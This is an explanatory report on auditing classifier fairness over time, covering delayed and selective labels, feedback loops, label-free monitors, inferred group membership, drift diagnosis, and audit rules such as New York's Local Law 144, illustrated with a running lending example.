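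When outcomes arrive late, a short window can contain no confirmed case of a rare class. Prati and de Faria (2026) calculate the chance of this in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. For a window of 60 cases and a class that makes up 5% of cases, the chance is about 5% if outcomes arrive at once and 17% if they arrive 25 cases late. If only half of the outcomes ever arrive, with the same 25-case delay, the chance rises to 41%. With a delay of 60 cases or more, the window never contains a confirmed case. To keep the chance constant, the auditor has to lengthen the window by the full delay.

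The effect of a label delay also depends on the speed of the drift. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a study of training on late labels, divides the delay by the length of the drift. It treats a ratio of 0.25 as safe and a ratio of 2 as unsafe, because at 2 the relation that produced a prediction has disappeared before the label arrives. Group B's miss rate rose over six months, so a one-year wait for labels gives a ratio of 2, and the lender would see the first sign of the rise six months after it had ended. With 30-day outcomes, the ratio would be about 0.17.

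Outcomes within a batch of loans also arrive at different times. If defaults take longer to confirm than repayments, but all defaults take equally long, the false negative rate is delayed but not biased, since it uses only defaulters. Prati and de Faria found an average error of 0.3 points in the true positive rate across 200 simulated streams of this kind. The rate is biased if the classifier tends to catch people who default early. Suppose that half of the 74 defaulters it flagged in B in December default within six months, but only 6 of the 26 it missed do. After six months the lender sees 43 defaults and a false negative rate of 14%. With the same pattern in A, A's rate is 5%, so the gap appears to be 9 points instead of 16. Comparing this batch with last year's completed one would suggest an improvement, so a fair comparison uses last year's batch as it stood after six months.

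Prati and de Faria fill in each missing outcome with an estimated probability and replace it when the true outcome arrives. They get the estimate by recalibrating the classifier's own score on outcomes already known, so any calibration error carries over to the error rates. When the delay is longer than the window, the measured rate consists entirely of these estimates. In one of their simulations, the rate was still accurate to within a percentage point on average. But if the inputs had not changed, estimates calibrated before July would put B's miss rate in December at about 6%. They would reproduce the old relation between scores and defaults, so the auditor could not use them to check whether it still holds.

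### Outcomes only for people the system accepts

*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) uses the term "infinite latency" for labels that never arrive. The lender in the running example avoids this problem because it has already made the loans that the classifier checks. If the classifier decided who gets a loan, the lender would never find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring and policing.

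Suppose the positive outcome is repayment, as in the lending example of Hardt and colleagues, and that 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B would repay. If the lender accepts 360 and 50 of them, the true positive rates are 90% and 50%. But the lender sees repayments only from people it accepted, so every repayer it can count is someone it accepted, and it measures a rate of 100% for both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap in true positive rates is always zero among accepted people. A windowed audit of this gap would pass every month, however unfair the decisions became.

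*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls evaluating a model only on accepted applicants the "known good-bad" approach. The alternative, "reject inference", estimates the outcomes of rejected applicants. Its errors grow with the rejection rate. If the lender rejects 60% of B's applicants and underestimates their repayment rate by 10 points, its decisions for B will look 6 points more accurate than they were, which could hide a violation of a 5-point tolerance. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true accuracy gap is within 5 points if the estimated gap and the bias from the estimated outcomes are each at most 2.5 points. The auditor still has to bound that bias without seeing the rejected applicants' outcomes.

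The most direct remedy is to accept a random few of the applicants the classifier would reject. If the lender accepts a tenth of them, about 5 of B's 50 rejected but creditworthy applicants will get loans and repay them. Counting each as ten gives an estimated true positive rate of 50/(50 + 50), or 50%, which is correct. But the estimate is noisy. If 3 or 7 happen to repay instead of 5, it becomes 63% or 42%. The lender also loses money on the randomly accepted applicants who default.

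Prati and de Faria tested this weighting on 284,807 real card transactions. They simulated a policy that hid the true outcomes of all flagged transactions except a random tenth. This hid most of the frauds that the classifier caught, so using only the known outcomes underestimated the true positive rate by about 42 points. Weighting the checked cases reduced the average error to half a point. Filling in the hidden outcomes with recalibrated scores gave an error of 1 point when labels arrived immediately, but 14 points when they arrived late. The weighting had an advantage in this test because it used the exact probability of each check, which a real auditor would know only if the organisation had randomised the checks itself.

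### Predictions that change the outcomes

Even when the lender sees every outcome, the classifier may have influenced some of them. Suppose 100 borrowers in each group would default if nobody called them, and the classifier flags 80 in each group for a call. The calls prevent 40 defaults in group A but none in group B, perhaps because the staff don't speak B's language. The lender then records 60 defaults in A and 100 in B, with 20 unflagged in each group. The audit shows miss rates of 33% in A and 20% in B, a 13-point gap against the group that benefited from the calls. It also counts the 40 borrowers whose defaults the calls prevented as false positives.

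This is an example of performativity, in which predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* shows that performativity can create a gap in error rates between groups without any change in the population. In one of its simulations, the outcome is whether a loan applicant becomes a homeowner, and the predictor uses only an unrelated random number, so its error rates are the same for both groups at first. After deployment, loan officers approve more applicants from one group if they are predicted to become homeowners. The loans help them buy homes, so more of the predictions come true. With the paper's parameters, approving all these applicants would cut the group's false positive rate from 31% to 14% and its false negative rate from 69% to 65%, while the other group's rates stayed the same. The gap comes entirely from the officers' decisions,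 since the predictor is as uninformative as before.

The paper recommends measuring fairness against counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened under a fixed course of action. In the call example, this is whether a borrower would have defaulted without a call. The classifier missed 20% of the borrowers in each group who would have. But the lender can't observe this outcome for anyone it called. It could estimate it by withholding calls from a random tenth of flagged borrowers and giving each of them ten times the weight, but this would deny help to people who may need it.

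*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. Doctors see the prediction and decide whether to book an early follow-up appointment. If these appointments work, fewer flagged patients return to hospital, so a smaller share of flags prove correct even though the model is as good as before.

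One study simulated a sudden change in patients' risk and compared CUSUM monitors that corrected for the doctors' decisions with one that did not. The uncorrected monitor was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected everyone, but only because the share of correct flags had already dropped when the model went into use. It was among the slowest in some of the other simulations. The most powerful monitor checked whether the model's predictions were overconfident in any of several groups. Its advantage over monitors that tracked correct predictions tended to be larger when the change was smaller or affected fewer people. However, its alarms are harder to interpret, because the model may have been overconfident in the affected group from the start.

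Randomising the appointments helped detection only when the change affected patients who received an appointment. It slowed detection of changes among patients who didn't, because there were fewer of them. Without randomisation, the monitors that correct by weighting need some flagged patients to go without follow-up and some unflagged patients to receive it. Such patients become rarer as doctors trust the model more, so a more accurate model can be harder to monitor.

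### Watching predictions instead of outcomes

An auditor who can't wait for outcomes can compare the predictions themselves. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, describe a monitoring system that does this. It ranks the scores within each group and divides them into equal-sized bins, such as the lowest tenth and the next tenth. For each bin b, it calculates

QDD_b = average score of group 1 in bin b − average score of group 2 in bin b

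Quantile demographic disparity (QDD) needs no outcomes and no cut-off between positive and negative decisions, and it is in the same units as the prediction. FairCanary also attributes the disparity to individual input variables, which helps to find its source.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the system on a simulated model that predicts starting salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, a software fault recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree. QDD fell from $156 to −$8,677, and the system attributed the change to education. They also tested two common measures based on a salary cut-off, with alert levels derived from the 80% rule. The difference in selection rates missed the fault at all three cut-offs tested, and the ratio caught it only at the highest.

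The demonstration used a single bin, so QDD was the difference between average predictions. The reported size is also puzzling, because a fifth of the applicants had a postgraduate degree, which the salary formula valued at $20,000, so the fault should have lowered women's average by about $4,000. The example still shows the method's main strength, which is finding faulty data within a day instead of after a year.

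QDD's weakness is that it can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose B has 1,000 borrowers with the same mix of scores in June and December, and the classifier flags 170 of them each time. In June, the classifier flags 94 of the 100 who later default. In December, after a factory closure that the inputs don't record, it flags only 74 of the 100. The miss rate has risen from 6% to 26%, but QDD is the same in both months because the scores are the same.

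Refining the measure cannot solve this. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic calculated from the inputs alone keeps the same distribution as long as the inputs do. A fixed classifier's scores are calculated from its inputs, so the same is true of them.

Like the share of people flagged, QDD can change while error rates stay the same. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using it alongside measures based on outcomes. For the lender, that would mean checking scores daily for faults and sudden shifts, and checking error rates when outcomes arrive. Until then, a steady QDD is not evidence that the gap in error rates is steady.

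### Missing and inferred group membership

FairCanary, like most of the monitors described so far, requires a record of each person's group. Lenders and employers often don't have one, and some infer the group from names or addresses. If the lender's method identifies 90% of the people in each group correctly, it labels 90 members of B and 90 members of A as B among December's defaulters. The classifier missed 26% of the defaulters in B and 10% of those in A, so the measured miss rate for "B" is 18%. For "A" it is 10.2%, which makes the measured gap 7.8 points instead of 16.

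In general, if the method's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes within each group,

measured gap = (p − q) × true gap

where p is the share of defaulters labelled B who really belong to B, and q is the share of defaulters labelled A who do. Here p is only 50%, because A is nine times as large and a tenth of it outweighs most of B. With 80% accuracy the measured gap would be 4.5 points, and the lender would pass a December audit with a 5-point tolerance.

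An auditor who knows p and q can divide the measured gap by p − q to recover the true gap, but this magnifies the noise. With 90% accuracy, the standard error of the corrected gap is 6.3 points, compared with 4.5 points when the lender has full records. The auditor also has to keep re-estimating p and q, for example by asking a sample of defaulters, because both change when the groups grow or shrink. If people move house and an address-based method gets worse, the measured gap will fall even though the classifier treats B no better.

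Inferring group membership can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose half of B's defaulters live in the factory town, and the classifier misses 40% of them and 12% of the other half. If the method classifies only the town's residents as members of B, the measured gap is about 30 points instead of 16.

Voluntary disclosure carries a similar risk. If B's members outside the town stopped answering an optional question about their group, B's measured miss rate would rise from 26% to 40% even though the classifier had not changed. The auditor should report the share of missing answers in each window next to the gap. The blank gender entries in the Barcelona employment records could have distorted the trend there in the same way. Searching for unnamed subgroups, as E-FairDrift does, can find people for whom the classifier works badly, but the auditor still needs group records to know whether they belong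 mostly to B.

### When the gap changes but the model is no worse

Even with complete and accurate data, a wider gap doesn't prove that the model has got worse. Suppose a classifier uses every borrower's exact risk of default, which is either 5% or 40%, and flags everyone at 40%. The groups differ only in the share of their members at high risk.

| Per 100 borrowers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
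| At 40% risk, all flagged | 50 | 25 |
| Defaults among flagged borrowers | 20 | 10 |
| Defaults among unflagged borrowers | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| False negative rate | 11% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 39% | 17% |

The false negative gap is 16 points, as large as the lender's in December, although no model could estimate the risks better from the same information. If B had started the year with A's mix and its high-risk members had gradually stopped borrowing, its miss rate would have risen from 11% to 27%. Retraining would not help, but lowering the threshold for calls would. The lender should still treat the alarm as real and act on it, because the change matters to borrowers who default without a call.

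Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show this more generally in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They consider optimal predictors, which give the true probability of the outcome for the available inputs. Groups may differ in how their inputs are distributed, in the risk that the same inputs imply, or in how common the outcome is. Optimal prediction doesn't guarantee equal performance on every measure in any of these cases. Equal false negative and false positive rates follow in only one case, when the groups differ only in how common the outcome is and the model doesn't use group membership.

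They recommend adding a controlled evaluation to the usual comparison. The auditor reweights the whole population to match a group's distribution of some variable, such as risk score, and compares the result with the group's actual performance. In the example above, giving A's borrowers B's risk mix would raise A's miss rate to 27%, so the case mix explains the whole gap. If B's actual miss rate were 40%, 13 points would remain unexplained. The arithmetic is the same as that used earlier to split the pooled gap into a gap term and a timing term, with risk levels in place of months.

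However, this method can make a bad model look acceptable. The classifier in the first section misses 10% of salaried defaulters and 40% of self-employed ones. If half of B's defaulters but only a fifth of A's are self-employed, the miss rates are 25% for B and 16% for A, and controlling for employment removes the gap. But a lender with better data on self-employed income might cut the 40% to 20%, which would help B more. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for the inputs can't show whether a difference is unavoidable or due to a poor fit.

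Which variables explain a gap also depends on the task. In US census data, the inputs explained more of the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same recorded circumstances had different chances of coverage depending on their race or ethnicity.

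Selective labels complicate these comparisons. If a lender chooses applicants using only recorded inputs, and every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance, a model that is optimal for accepted applicants is also optimal for the rest. If loan officers also rely on unrecorded impressions that predict repayment, the model may not be optimal for the rest, and the accepted applicants' data can't reveal the error.

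Detectors of overall error have a related problem, since a change in how common the outcome is can look like a decline in performance. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positives and 30% of negatives. If positives fall from 50% of cases to 5%, its overall error rate rises from 20% to 29%, even though both flagging rates stay the same. In simulations by Prati and de Faria, such changes increased DDM's false alarm rate by up to 70 percentage points. Monitors that tracked true positive and true negative rates separately showed no such increase on average. This gives auditors another reason to monitor false negative and false positive rates instead of accuracy.

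### Finding the cause of a decline

SHIFT, described in the section on drift detectors, tests separately for covariate shift and for concept drift, which Singh and colleagues call outcome shift. It calculates how much a group's error rate would change if the case mix changed but the error rate for each kind of case stayed the same. It counts that change as covariate shift and the remainder as outcome shift. In the self-employment example, a rise in a group's miss rate from 16% to 25% because more of its defaulters are self-employed is covariate shift. If the miss rate for the self-employed also rises from 40% to 50%, the group's miss rate reaches 30%, and the additional 5 points are outcome shift.

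The test uses one part of the data to find a badly affected group and the rest to check whether its decline exceeds the tolerance. This prevents a group that did badly by chance from counting as evidence against the model.

Singh and colleagues first simulated shifts confined to a subgroup, with 8,000 cases from each of two populations. SHIFT detected the outcome shift in 56% of simulated data sets, compared with 26% for a standard independence test and 6% for the maximum mean discrepancy. It detected the covariate shift in 94%, compared with 0% and 46% for the same two tests. SHIFT was less good at identifying the affected subgroup, with an accuracy of 74% for outcome shift and 42% for covariate shift. In another simulation, two variables had changed, one of them too slightly to matter. SHIFT identified only the important one as a cause of the decline, while the three comparison methods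 flagged both.

They then applied SHIFT to a model that predicts public health insurance coverage. The model was trained on census data from Nebraska, and its accuracy was 13.7 points lower when it was used in Louisiana. In a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana sample, accuracy was 19.4 points lower, and differences in demographic variables could explain the decline. They compared retraining the model for everyone with an update restricted to the affected subgroup and those variables. They measured performance by the probability that the model ranks a random insured person above a random uninsured one. This probability rose from 69.2% to 73.0% with full retraining and to 74.8% with the targeted update, but the confidence intervals of the two updates overlap.

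Full retraining also harmed one subgroup. It scored 41.8% on that subgroup, which is worse than guessing, while the targeted update scored 66.4%. This comparison is biased toward the targeted update because the researchers chose the subgroup for its decline under full retraining. The intervals are also wide, at 25% to 59% for full retraining and 47% to 84% for the targeted update.

Both main case studies compare places instead of periods, and the subgroups that SHIFT found each covered more than 40% of the target data. The studies therefore provide little evidence about gradual declines in model performance for small groups. SHIFT also needs true outcomes from both data sets, so the lender could not use it on December's loans until the following December. It tests for a decline in performance within each group, so it can miss a gap between two groups that widens because one group's error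 rate has fallen.

The second case study shows why it helps to diagnose a drop in accuracy before changing the model. A readmission model trained at an academic hospital was 6.1 points less accurate at a hospital serving poorer patients, and 15.4 points less accurate for one subgroup. SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as the leading explanation for both covariate and outcome shift. The researchers checked the records and found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable differently. After they corrected the difference, SHIFT no longer detected a significant decline from covariate shift in any subgroup. Retraining the model on the second hospital's data might have restored some accuracy without fixing the extraction problem.

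## What audit rules require and what a combined audit would report

### New York City's annual bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adopted a rule in 2023 that sets out the calculation. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members who move forward. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

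None of these figures is an error rate, so a tool with the lender's problem could easily comply. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 17% of the applicants from each of two groups every month, but increasingly picks the wrong people from group B, so that its miss rate for B's good candidates rises from 6% to 26%. The impact ratio stays at 1.00 because the selection rates remain equal. Selection rates are still more practical to audit than error rates, since employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done.

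An audit under the rule can also miss a change in selection rates, because the rule doesn't set the period that the data must cover. The audit must use data from the tool's actual use if there is enough. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of answers to common questions, an audit that covers only part of this history should include an explanation. So only a shorter window needs to be justified. In one of the rule's examples, an employer with three years of data may use all of it.

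Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants from each of groups A and B for 33 months, then drops to 35% for B. The monthly impact ratio falls to 0.70, below the 80% rule's threshold of 0.8. After three such months, the ratio for the full three years is still 0.975. If the employer kept adding new data to the old, the pooled ratio would take more than five and a half years from the change to fall below 0.8. A ratio calculated from only the latest twelve months of data would take nine months.

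The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and DCWP does not require employers to act on the results, although they remain subject to discrimination law. DCWP also sets no standard for statistical significance, and one selection can change a small group's ratio considerably. In one of the rule's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for this group because it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's size and selection rate.

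DCWP began enforcing the law in July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. Enforcement may become stricter, because the department now has more money and staff and a new division for research and analytics, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). But the audit requirements haven't changed. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

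### Hiring tools that looked fair on average

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system that looked acceptable when results were pooled across jobs, rather than over time, but not when the jobs were examined separately. The data come from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. They cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

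Researchers at pymetrics had earlier examined all applications together and found no difference large enough to attract scrutiny under the 80% rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result. The software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90.

They then calculated the ratios separately for each position with at least 30 applicants who reported their race. In 10.6% of these positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. The figure for Asian applicants was 5.3%. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended the affected groups at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

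Grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem. The combined ratios for Black and Asian applicants were below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

In an interview for Dunham's (2026) *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana gives the example of a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, so the averages look balanced. The same cancellation occurs in the lender's year, but across months instead of jobs. The "audit" in the article's title was the vendor's own analysis, not an audit under New York's law.

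About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so the study probably undercounted affected positions and applicants. The study also didn't measure how well anyone would have done the job, so it can't show whether the software made more mistakes for one group. An impact ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation but doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure impact ratios for each position. They point out that the city's example appears to merge data from different positions and employers. DCWP confirms that companies can share an audit even if they use the tool to hire for different kinds of jobs. Software with the pymetrics pattern could therefore satisfy New York's law.

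Even when positions are analyzed separately, each position's ratio covers up to four years of applications and can hide changes over that time. But splitting the data by both job and month would leave very few cases in each group. The average position had fewer than 90 applications from people who identified as Black, or about seven a month if they all arrived within a year. An auditor will usually have to choose the more important split, or analyze each job over the whole period and separately track changes over time with similar jobs pooled.

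### Monitoring duties in Europe and for US medical devices

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring continuous monitoring. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life, with tests against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Neither article requires error rates to be measured by group, or sets a window length or a tolerance.

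If the lender's classifier counted as high-risk, its provider could probably write a monitoring plan based on pooled annual rates. B's rising miss rate would then go unnoticed. A regulator could object that an annual average is a poor check on a system that must comply continuously, but would have a much stronger case if the plan set a limit for each quarter. Monitoring would also be harder if the lender bought the classifier from a vendor, because the vendor would have the duty to monitor it but the lender would hold the records of defaults and any records of group membership.

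These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Bommasani and colleagues. But Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, report that a political agreement has postponed the high-risk requirements while officials complete standards and guidance. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have delayed them until December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit systems. The delay gives regulators time to ask for windowed error rates for each group.

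In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published nonbinding draft guidance on medical AI. It recommends that manufacturers report performance for subgroups of patients when they apply to market a device, and it discusses plans for monitoring performance afterwards. Subgroup results from before launch would not have shown the main problem with the pneumonia model that Davis and colleagues studied, because its accuracy fell faster for Black patients only in the years after the first test.

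### What monitoring software provides

Commercial software can do much of the calculation. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, which Amazon had by then run for more than two years. The system records a model's inputs and outputs, analyses them in hourly batches, and sends an alert when a measure of bias passes a threshold. It can also compare predictions with true outcomes, but users must supply the outcomes and attach an identifier that matches each one to its prediction.

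The way the software tracks averages suits windowed audits well. It can store a total and a count for each hour, then combine them to calculate the average for any longer period. A lender could store the number of defaults and misses in each group the same way, and later calculate the miss rate for any month, quarter or year from these counts alone.

But hourly analysis is far too frequent for most error rates. Group B has 100 defaults a month, or about one every seven hours, so most hourly batches would contain none. The alert rule matters too, since the one in Amazon's Clarify tool wouldn't alert the lender until December. Someone still has to choose the groups, windows and tolerance, and the software can't make outcomes arrive sooner.

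### A combined report

An auditor doesn't have to wait for new laws to report more. DCWP describes its requirements as a minimum, so an auditor in New York could already publish windowed results alongside the pooled ones. For the lender, the main table of a combined report would look like this, with gaps in percentage points:

| Period | A's miss rate | B's miss rate | Gap | 95% confidence interval | Smallest detectable gap |
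|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 10% | 6% | −4.0 | −6.9 to −1.1 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 10% | 6% | −4.0 | −6.9 to −1.1 | 5.1 |
| July to September | 10% | 10.7% | +0.7 | −3.0 to 4.3 | 5.1 |
| October to December | 10% | 22% | +12.0 | 7.2 to 16.8 | 5.1 |
| Whole year | 10% | 11.2% | +1.2 | −0.7 to 3.0 | 2.6 |

The report should include the pooled rates because they are the most precise and can therefore reveal a small, constant gap. They also show how B as a group fared over the year.

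The quarterly rates show the late rise. The interval for October to December is entirely above the 5-point tolerance, and it would remain so after a Bonferroni correction for four quarters, at 5.9 to 18.1 points. B was also the better-served group until June, so a recent change is a more likely explanation than a flaw present from the start.

A quarter's data can reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more, so the 0.7-point gap from July to September gives limited reassurance. A reasonable rule for choosing the window is to use the shortest one whose smallest detectable gap is no larger than the tolerance. For B, that takes about 314 defaults, or slightly more than a quarter of data. A group with 10 defaults a month would need nearly two and a half years, and the report should state that requirement.

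Between reports, the lender also needs an alarm that stays valid however often someone checks it. The report should state the alarm's false alarm rate in plain terms, such as "on average, no more than one false alarm in five years". Set to that rate, the e-detector from the section on continuous inspection would not have raised an alarm by the end of December, because it needs about 410 pairs at December's miss rates. The quarterly table would have revealed the gap sooner. But if B's miss rate had suddenly jumped to 50%, the e-detector would have needed only about 85 pairs, or less than four weeks of B's defaults. The alarm is most useful for sudden, severe failures, and the table for slower ones.

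The last item is a list of events that require a new audit. Under New York's rule, an audit expires after a year, whatever has happened to the tool. An expiry date is sensible, since Facchini found that a model's treatment of different founders could change within a year even though its name and the prompts stayed the same. But some changes shouldn't wait for the next annual audit:

- a new version of the model or a new decision threshold
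- a change in who the system screens, as when Vanderbilt's hospital extended its suicide risk model to more patients
- a change in how the organisation records an important input
- a sharp rise in the share of cases with no recorded group or outcome
- an alarm from the continuous test

An organisation that buys its model may not know when the vendor updates it. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that public bodies' contracts with vendors guarantee access to change logs and incident reports. Private buyers could ask for the same access.

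In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) distinguishes between event-driven, periodic and continuous audits. A combined audit needs all three. Diakopoulos also expects a strong audit to be clear about its thresholds and the limits of its data. For the lender, the most important limit is delay, because the table for this year's loans won't be complete until the end of next year. The auditor should mark the figures as provisional until then.

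### Costs, and who sets the limits

Outcome data varies widely in cost. A lender learns about defaults from its ordinary records, but a hospital may need doctors to review cases, which gets expensive for a small group. Suppose a group makes up 2% of patients, a tenth of its cases are positive, and the auditor needs about 300 positives. Sampling only from that group takes about 3,000 reviews per window, or 500 hours of doctors' time at ten minutes each. A random sample of all patients would need about 150,000 people. Few hospitals could afford reviews on this scale every quarter, so a longer window for that group is the realistic choice.

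Calculating windowed rates also requires information about group membership, which many people prefer not to give. DCWP does not let auditors infer missing information, so a New York audit depends on what applicants report. Publishing results for short windows can also reveal individual outcomes. If the 17 Native American women in the rule's example applied over a year, they would average fewer than two a month. If only one applied in March, a published selection rate of 0% would reveal that she was not selected. The auditor can give monthly figures to the regulator in confidence and publish rates for small groups only over longer periods.

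False alarms take up staff time. With ten groups and two error rates, the lender would run 20 alarms. If each gives one false alarm every five years, staff would have to investigate about four a year, which a large bank can manage. A small employer whose tool screens a few hundred people a year would gain little from windows or alarms, because it would have too little data to detect any but very large gaps. For such an employer, a pooled audit that states the smallest gap it could detect is probably enough.

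Publishing more detail may also carry a legal risk. An employer that reports a bad quarter gives potential plaintiffs evidence that a competitor that reports only a pooled ratio does not. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings will make vendors less willing to share data. Organisations are therefore unlikely to publish windowed results voluntarily, so regulators have good reason to require them from every organisation above a certain size.

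The operator should not choose the windows or the tolerance, because it benefits from passing the audit. New York City disqualifies auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in it, but leaves the choice of period open. It would be better for the auditor to derive the windows from the expected number of cases, using a published rule such as the one above, and to fix them before seeing any results.

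Setting the tolerance means judging how much unequal treatment is acceptable, and statistical expertise doesn't qualify an auditor to make that judgement. A regulator could set a maximum for each sector after hearing from the people affected. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before deployment, instead of only reporting harm later. Publishing the intervals also lets readers apply their own tolerance. For example, the lender's last quarter exceeds any tolerance up to 7 points.

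The choice of outcome can matter more than either. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe a US algorithm that chose patients for additional care by predicting their future costs instead of their medical need. Less money had gone to Black patients with comparable illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated their need. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that checked the predictions against actual costs might have found equal error rates in every quarter. The lender's audit similarly counts a borrower as missed only if the borrower defaults, so it ignores people who kept up their payments by going without food or medicine and might also have needed a call.
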